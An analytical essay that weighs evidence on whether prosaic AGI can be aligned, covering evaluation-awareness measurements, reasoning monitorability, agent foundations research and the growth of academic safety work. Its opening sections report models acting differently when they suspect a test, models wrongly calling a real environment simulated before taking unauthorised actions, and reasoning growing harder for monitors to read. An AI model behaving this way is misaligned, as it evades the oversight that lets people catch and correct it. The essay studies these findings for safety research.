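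Anthropic examines a model's internal activity to look for signs that it is aware of being tested but doesn't say so. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) lists the share of audit transcripts in which a model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The share was 32% for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

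A model that suspects a test might behave unusually well, or it might take risks because it thinks nothing is real. Astra often considered whether AISI's challenges were simulated, and it sometimes correctly noticed mistakes in the simulation, so its attacks there may exaggerate what it would do in a real environment. AISI adds that models from other companies have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before taking unauthorised actions. A model that attacks only when it thinks the target is fake is therefore still dangerous.

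Better tests can reduce the problem. In OpenAI's simulated coding work, a judge that compared Astra's simulated session with the original picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. In the tasks where neither model showed awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for severe misbehaviour than Sol. This is better evidence than a high score on an obvious test, although it doesn't rule out awareness that the models didn't express.

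### The gap between present models and AGI

Even perfect information about today's models would leave open whether the same methods work on far more capable ones. Apollo observed no false labels in 20,000 control runs where the instructions explained the harm that false labels would cause. This makes a true rate above about 1 in 6,700 unlikely, but only for Astra in that situation. More runs would not show how an AGI would behave when it has opportunities that Astra never had.

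The experiments that come closest to testing alignability have a weaker system supervise a stronger one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents outperformed human researchers, and the team concludes that automating this kind of research is already practical. If so, each generation of models may be able to help people align the next.

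Bowkis and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. Where no benchmark can settle whether an answer is right, human reviewers have to judge it, and optimisation skews an agent's mistakes towards the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Different agents may also make the same mistakes because they share training data and weights. Even if each individual result is correct, the results together could then lead to an overconfident conclusion that a system is safe.

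Chen and colleagues accept this distinction. They chose benchmarked faults partly because the agents' errors would be easy to detect, and they warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research. Some of the faults that matter most in an AGI may have no benchmark, because weaker models rarely or never show them.

People may also lose their best way of supervising these systems. Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning. According to Transformer, AISI found that it could solve mathematics problems this way that would take a human expert about half an hour, about a tenfold improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. It also has more control over what it writes when it reasons in text. OpenAI found no sign that it hides complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and most of the worrying results come from tests that instructed it to avoid detection.

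However, OpenAI expects that if later models get worse at a similar rate, it will soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at the company, told others he was "deeply worried" by the trend.

The trend could also get worse for reasons unrelated to training. Astra uses a *looped transformer*, which passes information through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes each word. OpenAI is quite confident that this design did not cause Astra's greater control over its written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. One of them, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring.

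A decline in monitoring strengthens the second part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which assumes that developers can't see what an AI is planning. But the decline might be temporary, because researchers are working on ways to read a model's internal activity. Assuming the decline had a 50% chance of happening if people can align AGI in time and a 70% chance if they can't, the likelihood ratio is about 0.7.

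### Where researchers disagree

Much of the disagreement is about this gap rather than the results. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) that most current language models are fairly well aligned. He thinks the hard parts, such as overseeing systems smarter than their overseers and training AI to pursue goals over long periods, are still ahead. He and Leike could agree on every figure in Astra's system card and still give different credences that AGI can be aligned.

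Surveys give only a rough idea of what the wider field thinks. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Some respondents read a description by the computer scientist Stuart Russell of how an AI that optimises an incomplete goal can produce results that nobody wants. Of these respondents, 57% said this problem was "harder" or "much harder" than other problems in AI.

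That is not a credence that people will fail, because a problem can be harder than most others in AI and still be solved in time. Researchers have since solved many problems that looked hard in 2023. The respondents also answered before any of the experiments described here, and many of them had probably never worked on alignment.

### What range of credences the evidence allows

The table combines the five kinds of evidence for three imaginary readers who all start with a 50% credence that people can align prosaic AGI in time. The middle reader uses the ratios given above. All the numbers are illustrative.

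| Evidence | Optimist | Middle reader | Pessimist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow training has broad effects | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Training removes known faults | 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Newer models do better in most tests | 2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Agents have caused incidents | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Reasoning is getting harder to monitor | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Combined ratio | 3.9 | 0.9 | 0.24 |
| Credence after starting from 50% | 80% | 47% | 19% |

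All of these readers are being reasonable, so it seems defensible for someone who starts from 50% to end anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Someone who starts from 30% would end between about 9% and 63%. Multiplying the ratios treats the kinds of evidence as independent, but they overlap. Allowing for this would bring both the optimist and the pessimist closer to 50%. The optimist's evidence overlaps because companies improve test scores partly by training away known faults, and the pessimist's because the incidents and the loss of monitoring both result partly from the models' growing capability.

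The experiments provide little evidence about whether alignment is possible in principle. They show that some settings of a network produce much better behaviour than others, which few people doubted, and the failure of a particular training method could not show that good settings don't exist. A credence above 90% that alignment is possible in principle is reasonable, mostly because the impossibility proofs are weak.

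If "alignable" also requires that alignment add little expense or delay, the credence must be lower than the credence that alignment is solved in time. An improvement that needs only 2,400 training examples adds little of either. But OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use at what it calls "significant compute cost", and withholding GPT-6.1 Astra delayed a product in a highly competitive market. If a solution that arrives in time has a 50% to 90% chance of being affordable and fast enough for companies to use, the range becomes roughly 10% to 70%.

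Bounded alignment, meaning that behaviour is almost always acceptable, deserves a credence of perhaps 30% to 90%, higher than full alignment by the same date. Astra was flagged for severe misbehaviour in about 1 in 1,600 simulated coding tasks. At a million such tasks a day, that rate would produce about 630 severe flags. Whether people would accept this depends on how much damage the worst cases could do, which is likely to grow as the systems become more capable.

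## Whether agent foundations is necessary

Some researchers think that no amount of testing will be enough to align AGI, because the worst failures may first appear in a system too powerful to correct. They want a mathematical theory of reasoning and agency first. MIRI called its core programme for building such a theory *highly reliable agent design*. Many people in AI safety think this research deserves some effort, but the credence in Leech's list is for the much stronger claim that nobody can align AGI without it.

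### What the research studies

The standard mathematical models of a rational agent leave out much of what makes real agency hard. AIXI, the best-known example, considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. The model places AIXI outside its world and gives it unlimited computing time, but a real machine has to fit inside the world it reasons about and can't run every program.

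*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who describes the research as an attempt to remove such simplifications. One topic is how an agent can model a world that contains it. Another is how an agent can trust a more capable one without simulating it. A chess novice can be confident that a grandmaster will beat him even though he can't predict her moves, and researchers want a formal account of that kind of confidence.

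Decision theory is also part of the programme. Suppose two copies of the same program play a game in which each scores more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both score more if they cooperate than if both betray. An agent that treats the other copy's choice as fixed will betray it. The other copy reasons the same way, so both betray and score less than if they had cooperated. Academic philosophers have mostly compared two older theories, but MIRI's researchers have worked almost entirely on *functional decision theory*, in which the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the procedure that both copies run.

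Logical uncertainty is the easiest topic to illustrate with numbers. Suppose someone has to guess whether 8,051 is prime. About one in nine numbers near it is prime, so she might start at 11%. Noticing that it is odd doubles her credence to 22%, and ruling out 3 and 5 as factors should raise it to about 42%. Then she discovers that 8,051 is 83 × 97, and her credence falls to zero.

Every step is sensible, but ideal Bayesian reasoning allows none of them. If a statement B follows from a statement A, probability theory requires

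P(B) ≥ P(A)

The axioms of arithmetic imply that 8,051 is not prime, so under probability theory, anyone certain of the axioms must be certain of this from the start. They can't learn anything from the fact that the number is odd, because an ideal reasoner would already know it. Initial credences of 11% and 90% that the number is prime both violate the theory, which gives no reason to prefer 11%.

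Any real machine has this problem, since it will often have to act before it can work out everything that follows from the information it has. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed a solution called *logical induction*. It treats probabilities as market prices and requires that no efficient trader could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Their algorithm meets this requirement, but it is far too slow for practical use.

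### Four cases for doing it

Rice and Manheim found that supporters and critics were often arguing about different claims. They distinguish four cases for the research.

| Case | What the research would provide | Is it necessary for alignment? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidental utility | Some insight into topics relevant to safety | Not claimed |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, with or without a finished theory | Yes |
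| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up | Yes |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict how any given agent will act | Yes |

The case from incidental utility is the easiest to defend. Wei Dai, an independent researcher, has argued that decision theory helps people understand how an AI with a flawed decision procedure could fail. He didn't compare this benefit with the value of other safety research, so his argument can't settle whether another researcher should work on decision theory or something else. Dai has also worried that the same insights could make AI more capable, and gave this as a reason he stopped working on decision theory.

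*Deconfusion* is MIRI's word for learning to think clearly about something that used to be baffling, as mathematicians did with infinity. Supporters of deconfusion research compare aligning AGI without such clarity to planning a flight to the Moon before anyone has invented calculus. On this view, the research could succeed without producing a finished theory, as long as people understood minds and agency well enough to notice their mistakes.

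One reply is that other research also clears up confusion. Psychology or experiments on neural networks may teach people more about agency than work on idealised agents does. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects instead that the theory is too far removed from AGI. Researchers would have to apply a theory of ideal reasoning to machine learning and then apply the result to AGI, and an imprecise theory becomes less reliable with each step. If each step in a chain of reasoning is right 80% of the time, a conclusion five steps away is right only 33% of the time.

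Shah objects to only some kinds of deconfusion. He thinks it was important to show what is wrong with the idea that people could just unplug a dangerous AGI, because that idea is directly about AGI. He is doubtful about research several steps removed from AGI, which in his view includes most of MIRI's.

Rice and Manheim define a precise theory as one that still works across two or more such steps. Their example is an economics that could build up from individual preferences to inflation and recessions. Both precise specification and prediction require such a theory of agency. Shah doubts that one exists, and Christiano expects the details of good reasoning to be messy.

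### One safe system or every system

Precise specification and prediction differ in how many systems the theory has to cover. Let P(x) mean that people understand an AI system x well enough to predict how it will act. The two cases then require

- precise specification: there exists an x such that P(x);
- prediction: for all x, P(x).

Abram Demski, then a MIRI researcher, pointed out in 2020 that an architect can design a bridge she knows will stand without being able to judge every bridge in the world. He expected that people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up. Yudkowsky had written in 2006 that success would require enough mastery "to build a complete working rationalist out of toothpicks and rubber bands".

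The weaker requirement has a practical drawback, because a design that people fully understand is useful only if someone builds it before a rival builds something else. If AGI is prosaic and arrives soon, its developers will be using large neural networks, so a safe design of another kind will protect people only if those developers stop and wait for it.

A theory that covered every system would avoid this problem, since people could apply it to whatever the companies had built. But it would have to cover programs that nobody designed to be understood, and Rice's theorem rules out a method that is right about every program's behavior. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, thinks this goal is too ambitious unless the theory restricts the agent's design.

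John Wentworth, an independent researcher pursuing the prediction goal, is aiming for less exact predictions. He compares this to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. A theory that was usually right about the broad behaviour of trained systems wouldn't conflict with Rice's theorem. Wentworth thinks the prediction case is correct and enough to make the research the top priority, but he doesn't think the priority depends on it. No MIRI researcher seems to have made this case, although critics have sometimes attributed it to them.

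Rice and Manheim combine the cases into one condition. The research is promising if AI safety matters, safety research on machine learning is unlikely to succeed, and at least one of deconfusion, precise specification and prediction would work. The second part doesn't depend on how good the theory is. Someone who thinks empirical research has a 60% chance of being enough can't consistently assign more than 40% to the claim that agent foundations is necessary.

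### Dewey's estimate and Soares's replies

Daniel Dewey published a detailed outside estimate in 2017, when he led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder. He agreed with MIRI that existing models such as AIXI are unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced AI unless they have a description of what it is doing that makes them confident it is aligned. But he doubted that MIRI's research would provide that description.

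| Claim | Dewey's credence |
| --- | --- |
| The theory will apply to early advanced AI systems | About 25% |
| If mature, it would significantly help to align them, assuming little other alignment research | About 20% |
| If mature, it would be very helpful, given the other research people are likely to do | About 10% |

The first figure was low because Dewey knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to fix or prevent a problem in it. AIXI was close to MIRI's kind of work and hadn't been applicable to real systems, though two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that it inspired their work. A real AI could at best approximate the theory, and the approximation might lose the theory's attractive properties. The theory's concepts might also be wrong for describing a neural network, even if someone could force the description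 to fit.

He went down to 20% partly because the research had so few advocates among AI researchers. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had reviewed five of MIRI's papers for the funder, and their reviews gave Dewey's team the impression that other technical work would reduce risk more. Dewey considered whether MIRI's unusual style explained the lack of support, since he thought its decision theory was very good philosophy that professional philosophers had mostly ignored. But many of the reviewers had understood the papers and still weren't convinced.

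The last step, to 10%, reflects Dewey's credence of about 75% that other approaches look more promising, above all training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He thought an AI would be unlikely to reach a catastrophic decision if people would endorse every step in its reasoning. The AI also wouldn't need a perfect model of human values, since it could tell from even a vague one that people don't want to be killed.

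If the 20% and the 75% were independent, the result would be 0.2 × 0.25 = 5%. Dewey's 10% fits better if the two are linked, which is plausible because learning from human examples is more likely to go wrong if engineers need an exact theory of reasoning. But the figures are rough, and Dewey put question marks after the 25% and the 75%.

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, called Dewey's account of the basic case decent but disagreed with parts of it. Dewey had written that even minor design mistakes are likely to be catastrophic. Soares thought a serious flaw would most likely produce a system that doesn't work, or one so obviously misaligned that its developers know not to use it. He worried about early choices that look small but make the eventual system extremely hard to align. He compared such a choice to the early 1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece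 of text, which still causes security holes decades later.

Soares also thought AIXI was a poor test of whether theory is useful, because it mostly combined ideas the field already used. He preferred the examples of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. Engineers use Bayesian reasoning to justify and compare machine learning methods without running an ideal Bayesian, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in the same way. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the theory would be too slow to run. Yudkowsky had similarly written in 2016 that usable techniques would probably have very simple cores and that the complicated parts would not carry over to real AI.

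These replies give more support to the claim that theory could help than to the claim that it is necessary. Dewey had asked for an example of this kind of theory preventing a problem in an AI system, but Soares's examples come from more general mathematics.

Two developments since 2017 affect the estimate in opposite directions. Much of Dewey's 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look like the machine learning of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that he thought familiar and unfamiliar systems were equally likely, and that the theory had a 10% chance of applying to familiar systems and a 40% chance of applying to unfamiliar ones. Raising the probability of familiar systems from 50% to 80% would lower his estimate from 25% to 16%.

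On the other hand, companies have not quite taken the approach that Dewey favoured. They train reasoning models largely by rewarding whatever reasoning leads to success, whether or not people would endorse the steps. Those models start from human writing, so they may keep many human habits of thought, but his argument for approved reasoning doesn't fully apply to them. This is a reason to give the alternatives a little less than 75%.

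### Why "very helpful" and "necessary" are different

Dewey estimated whether a mature theory would be very helpful, while Leech's credence is about whether one is necessary. Neither figure can simply replace the other, because a theory could be very helpful even if alignment would succeed without it, and a necessary theory would be no help if researchers couldn't understand it.

The following probabilities are illustrative, but they agree with Dewey's 10%.

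| Possibility | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Other research is enough, and the theory adds little | 60% |
| Other research could be enough, but the theory greatly improves the odds | 6% |
| Only the theory would work, and it applies to the first AGIs | 4% |
| Only the theory would work, and it doesn't apply to the first AGIs | 10% |
| No research would work in time | 20% |

The theory is very helpful in the second and third rows, which add up to 10%, and necessary in the third and fourth, which add up to 14%. Moving probability between the first and fourth rows could put the probability that the theory is necessary almost anywhere from 4% to 74% without changing Dewey's 10%.

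Dewey's 10% limits the chance that the theory is both necessary and usable on the first AGIs, since such a theory would be very helpful. His figure assumes that the research has matured, so the overall chance that the theory is very helpful is lower. If the theory had a 20% chance of maturing in time, his figure would imply at most a 2% chance that it does so and turns out to be very helpful.

Someone can therefore have a low credence that agent foundations research will help and a high credence that it is necessary, and anyone who holds both should be very worried. Dewey was more optimistic because he thought other research would probably be enough. He still supported funding some of MIRI's work, partly because so few others were doing it.

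### Realism about rationality

Whether a theory of agency could apply to large neural networks depends partly on whether intelligence has a simple, exact description. In 2018, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, described the disagreement by comparing momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists have an exact equation for momentum. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but nobody can write a simple equation for a badger's fitness, because it depends on nearly everything about the animal and its surroundings. Ngo called the view that intelligence is more like momentum *realism about rationality*. He thought intelligence was more like fitness, because human reasoning and neural networks are both messy.

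Kosoy disputed the example, arguing that fitness is just an organism's expected number of descendants and that biologists often study it with mathematical models. The details of a particular animal are messy because they are accidents of its history, but a general theory can still be simple. She added that people built cannons before Newton and steam engines before thermodynamics, so the success of trial and error in deep learning doesn't show that no theory exists.

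Ngo answered that an abstract theory of evolution may be correct and still not help anyone build an organism or understand how one works. A theory of intelligence might similarly yield conclusions such as "agents with more computing power do better in new environments", which are true but don't help with safety. This seems to be the stronger of his two points, because it applies even if intelligence does have simple laws.

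Others argued about whether better methods are simpler or more complicated. The standard way to multiply two large matrices takes a number of steps that grows with the cube of their size. Other methods need far fewer steps for very large matrices, but the best of them are much more complicated. If intelligence is similar, the most capable systems will also be the hardest to describe. However, people who want a safe system may not need the best method, and a comparatively simple one may do well enough.

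A full explanation of how birds fly is extremely complicated, but engineers can build aircraft that are faster than any bird and easier to understand. By analogy, this supports the claim that at least one understandable AGI could exist. It gives much less reason to expect that we could predict the behaviour of an AGI that is as hard to understand as a bird.

Several people on MIRI's side denied that the question was their crux. Demski wrote in 2018 that he didn't believe in a true rationality or a true decision theory "out there in the world". He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused about agency, and because AI safety seemed fairly hopeless while people were so confused. When Shah later questioned him, Demski agreed that researchers could learn more about ideal agents and partly agreed that this would help them build AI they understood better, but he didn't think they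 would manage it in time. His case for the work rested mainly on how bad he thought the alternatives were.

Part of the dispute was about words. Shah took the denial of realism to mean that a theory of rationality would be about as exact as a theory of liberalism, while Demski was thinking of something closer to population genetics. Ngo came to prefer asking how much we can learn about the AGIs people worry about from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. That is a better question because researchers can study it by comparing ideal models with trained ones.

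Kosoy has described how a theory could help with messy systems even if it doesn't match them exactly. *Q-learning* is a simple method by which a program learns the value of each action in each situation, and mathematicians have proved that it learns the correct values under certain conditions. *Deep Q-learning* replaces the table of values with a neural network. Its inventors modeled it on Q-learning, though no comparable proof covers it. Alignment researchers might likewise prove that an impractical system is aligned, then argue that a practical one resembles it closely enough to be aligned too.

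That would be much better than nothing, but it would not provide the guarantee that attracts many people to theory. Researchers would need to test the argument from resemblance on real networks, so even a successful theory would probably depend on empirical alignment.

### What has happened to the research

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. From 2017 it put most of its effort into a different, engineering-heavy programme. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this programme had "largely failed". MIRI continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale, although it began to cut back its alignment research as a whole in late 2020 (MIRI 2024).

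In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and public communication above research. It thought the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. When most of its researchers were polled in late 2023, their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. One contributor to the update argued instead that MIRI's real advantage in the longer run was research, including theory that could support safety standards.

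The agent foundations team left MIRI in June 2024. MIRI praised the team's work but said that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about it producing significant results in time. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (abramdemski, 2024) wrote more bluntly that MIRI had eliminated the team. By then he had been out of a job for over a month and hadn't found funding. One MIRI employee, speaking personally, still considered the team a clear success whose ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency.

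Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope that anyone would finish the theory in time, but they had no more confidence in current methods than before, so MIRI's change of direction was not an admission that the theory was unnecessary. They concluded that people should stop trying to align AGI for now and look for ways to make humans smarter first. The change is evidence, from people with good reason to want the theory to succeed, that it is hard to complete, but it has little bearing on whether alignment is possible without the theory.

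AI may also have changed how fast agent foundations research can progress. The best models can now do substantial research-level mathematics, which no model could when MIRI gave up on the team. But most of the difficulty in agent foundations is deciding which definitions are worth proving things about, and those decisions can't be checked against known answers. Progress could become much faster if the obstacle were instead a shortage of proofs.

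The work continues in smaller groups. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited applications for a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third in a series, with about 35 places. The topics included decision theory, logical induction and how agents with limited computing power should reason.

AIXI Labs, a non-profit in London, is trying to connect the theory to current AI. Its researchers study which variants of AIXI behave dangerously and which changes make them safer. They plan to apply the most promising changes to agents built from language models. One starting point is Michael Cohen's work on cautious versions of AIXI with provable safety properties. The UK AI Security Institute partly funds the project.

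The plan depends on the belief that agents trained to pursue rewards over long periods become more like AIXI as they become more capable. AIXI Labs acknowledges that it needs to make this claim more rigorous. A commenter on its announcement argued that being able to define a series of agents that approaches AIXI doesn't mean the systems companies train will follow it. AIXI maximises its reward, whereas developers use reward as a signal of what they want and change the training when the signal fails. Because AIXI ignores the purpose of the signal, it may be a poor guide to systems that people selected for responding to that purpose.

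Theorists also disagree about the choice of AIXI. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* notes that agent foundations researchers often use it as an example of what not to do, while some leading machine learning researchers view it more favourably. So two people could agree that a theory of agency is necessary but disagree about whether AIXI Labs is working on it.

There is some evidence that ideal models describe part of how real networks, including language models, learn. In 2025, Peter Bloem showed that first training a network on an artificial task related to *Solomonoff induction*, the prediction method inside AIXI, made it better at predicting text later. But a model that predicts better isn't necessarily easier to align.

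No published result from 2025 or 2026 seems to show agent foundations fixing a safety problem in a leading model. AIXI Labs has only announced a plan to do something like this. Its founder, Cole Wyeth, has doubts about the timing. He increasingly thinks AGI may come quite soon and is moving from curiosity-driven theory to more direct safety work, partly because his earlier beliefs about the limits of language models hadn't led to correct predictions. His organisation expects its practical safeguards to succeed only if there is slightly more time and alignment is easy, whereas people who call agent foundations necessary usually have the opposite situation in mind.

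### How high the credence can be

The chance that empirical alignment is enough sets the strongest limit on the credence that agent foundations is necessary, because the two can't add up to more than 100%. The readers in the previous section had credences in timely alignment from about 20% to 80%. If nearly all their hope comes from empirical work, their maximum credence that agent foundations is necessary runs from about 80% down to 20%.

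The actual credence should be well below that maximum. Empirical research could fail because people ran out of time, in which case a slower line of research wouldn't have helped. Or a theory other than agent foundations might supply what was missing. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) describes Sequent, a non-profit founded by members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the research organisation Timaeus. Its founders think the companies' empirical programmes are unlikely to give people confidence in a superintelligent system before they train it. This is close to MIRI's complaint, but Timaeus is known for studying how neural networks develop during training, which is very different from decision theory.

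For example, a reader who gives empirical methods a 50% chance of working might think agent foundations is the missing piece in a quarter of the cases where they fail, which puts the credence that it is necessary at 12.5%. A pessimist who gives them 20% and uses half instead of a quarter would reach 40%, and an optimist who gives them 80% and uses a tenth would reach 2%. A credence above about 40% would require confidence that experiments will fail, that more time for them wouldn't help, and that no other theory would do. Neither the failures of 2026 nor the record of agent foundations justifies confidence in all three.

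### What universities could do if the theory were necessary

If agent foundations turned out to be necessary, universities could still produce the theory. Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, is an academic at the Australian National University, though he also works at DeepMind and is research director of AIXI Labs. At IDSIA, a Swiss research institute with university ties, Jürgen Schmidhuber developed the *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help it meet its goal.

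The Gödel machine illustrates both the value of academic theory and its usual weakness. It gives researchers who worry about self-modifying AI an exact model of a system that changes itself only after proving that the change serves its goal. But that goal is whatever the machine started with, so a machine with a bad goal would pursue it more effectively after every change.

Universities also have people with the right training. Philosophers work on decision theory, and mathematicians and computer scientists work on logic, proof and learning theory. But Rice and Manheim found that no academic discipline had embraced or fully evaluated MIRI's research. AIXI Labs also complains that academics have largely abandoned the branch of mathematics that AIXI depends on.

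A funder with a high credence that agent foundations is necessary would need to pay logicians and decision theorists to work on questions about AI that their fields don't yet reward, since few are likely to take up those questions on their own.

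## How much academic research helps, and how quickly

University researchers have sometimes helped alignment without intending to. Besides inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial training, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* lists imitation learning, in which a system copies demonstrations, and TAMER (2009), which lets a person train an agent by signalling approval or disapproval as it acts. TAMER is an early relative of the human feedback methods that companies now use on language models. Another example is *empowerment* (2005), a measure of how much control an agent has over its own future, which could help researchers notice when an AI is gaining too much control.

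### Examples picked with hindsight

Leech chose these examples for their relevance, so they can't show how often academic work is relevant. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) reports that eight leading AI conferences accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 alone. Nine useful lines of work in two decades is a small number for a field of that size, even if each line contains many papers.

We know a little more about the yield of direct work. The two pieces that Leech rated above his academic examples came from a review of about 50 pieces, all from 2019, which is a rate of about one in 25. These are one person's judgements, but the comparison favours direct work by a wide margin.

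The examples also don't show what would have happened without universities. Alignment researchers who needed a way to train an agent from approval might have invented one within a year, in which case TAMER saved them at most a year. A fairer test would be to draw a few hundred papers at random from 2010 conferences and check which ones alignment researchers have since relied on.

Even if general AI research has helped alignment so far, it may help less as the field grows, as one commenter on Leech's post expected. Early on, better tools and basic models help with almost every nearby problem. Later the field branches out, and a smaller share of each year's work is relevant to alignment. This would not apply if mainstream researchers began trying to solve alignment themselves, which has started to happen since 2020.

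### How large the field has become

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the largest machine learning conferences. A language model classified each paper as mainly about the safety of advanced AI or not, based on its title and abstract.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
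| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

Silva found nearly the same trend at ten conferences, from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The two counts aren't fully independent, because they share three conferences and both use a language model to classify papers. But the growth is far too large to be an artefact of either method.

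Most of the growth came from outside the specialist community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available had such a link, or about 16%. Some of the other 804 papers probably came from companies rather than universities, and the search missed some links. Still, Leech predicted in 2020 that ordinary academic incentives might one day produce more safety work than the specialists do, and mainstream researchers now seem to produce more of it at these conferences.

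Part of the increase may be relabeling. Once safety became fashionable, people had a reason to describe work on reliability or language model training as safety work, and a classifier that reads only abstracts would count it. The dataset's creators also warn that they didn't score papers for how much they reduce existential risk, because language models judge this badly.

The new work is concentrated in a few areas. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 657 of the 2,328 safety papers, and training methods for alignment account for 457. There are 34 papers on scheming and deception, 27 on agent foundations and 9 on control, the study of how to keep people safe even if a model is misaligned. The conference figures understate the work on these topics, since much of it appears in blog posts and reports. But a funder who relied on universities to cover the whole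 field would leave large gaps.

The totals also depend on what counts as safety. Silva criticises the field for treating racial discrimination as an ethics issue rather than a safety issue, and found that only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mention race. Leech counted parts of algorithmic fairness as relevant to alignment. If he was right, a count of papers labelled as safety omits some relevant academic work, although the link from fairness to AGI needs a separate argument.

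Headcounts have grown more slowly than paper counts. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts roughly 1,100 direct researchers and staff, with 604 in technical work and the rest in areas such as policy and advocacy. The number in technical work had grown by about 21% a year. A commenter pointed out that each new edition raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the current number of technical researchers might be 50–100% higher than reported, or 900 to 1,200.

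Another commenter guessed that capabilities research was growing by 30–40% a year. If it grew by 35% a year for ten years while technical safety grew by 21% a year, the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers would triple. Academic growth could offset some of this, because the headcount leaves out most of the people who wrote the 804 papers.

The available funding figures don't separate universities from other recipients. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that the funder has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI, including non-profits, universities and individuals. Coefficient Giving dominates private funding for published safety research, with credits in 120 of the conference papers, compared with 10 for the next philanthropic funder. But those 120 are only about 5% of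 the total, so most safety papers either had other support or didn't credit Coefficient Giving.

Public money is harder to trace. According to Transformer, US federal agencies have a limited appetite for alignment research. In May 2026, Singapore convened a meeting of scientists to encourage public and private investment in safety research. The meeting produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out priorities but not a budget. According to the same document, total investment in AI this year is on track to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy.

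### How much less academic work is worth

Leech meant his 80% discount on academic work to be harsh. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the true discount was probably larger. He thought there was about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions. But he thought alignment probably needs very focused attention, and that people trying to do something else won't help much with its core problems. He guessed that direct work produces about 70% of the total value.

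To convert this into a discount, let D be the number of direct researchers, R the number of relevant academics, d the discount and v the share of all value that comes from direct work. Then

v = D / (D + R(1 − d))

and therefore

d = 1 − (D/R) × (1 − v)/v

This example assumes 200 direct researchers and the 2,340 relevant academics from the earlier worked example. If direct researchers produce 70% of the value (v = 70%), the discount is 1 − 0.0855 × 0.4286, or about 96%. At Leech's 80% discount, the academics would equal 468 direct researchers and produce 70% of the value. The two men therefore had almost exactly opposite views of who produces most of the value, though their discounts look fairly similar.

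The 96% depends on how many academics count as relevant. Shlegeris's estimate puts the total academic contribution at the equivalent of about 86 direct researchers, but doesn't specify whether that comes from a few academics doing useful work or many doing slightly useful work.

| Transfer share (illustrative) | Relevant academics | Discount that gives direct work 70% of the value |
| --- | --- | --- |
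| 0.01 | 117 | 27% |
| 0.05 | 585 | 85% |
| 0.2 | 2,340 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 5,850 | 99% |

At a transfer share of about 3.7%, Leech's 80% discount and Shlegeris's 70% are both correct, so some of the dispute over the discount may be about the transfer share. Anyone who has already lowered the transfer share because academics aren't trying to align AGI would be double-counting if they also raised the discount for that reason. Leech used the overlap terms in his formula to account for the effect of actually trying to solve the problem, and he admitted this might not be the right way to do it.

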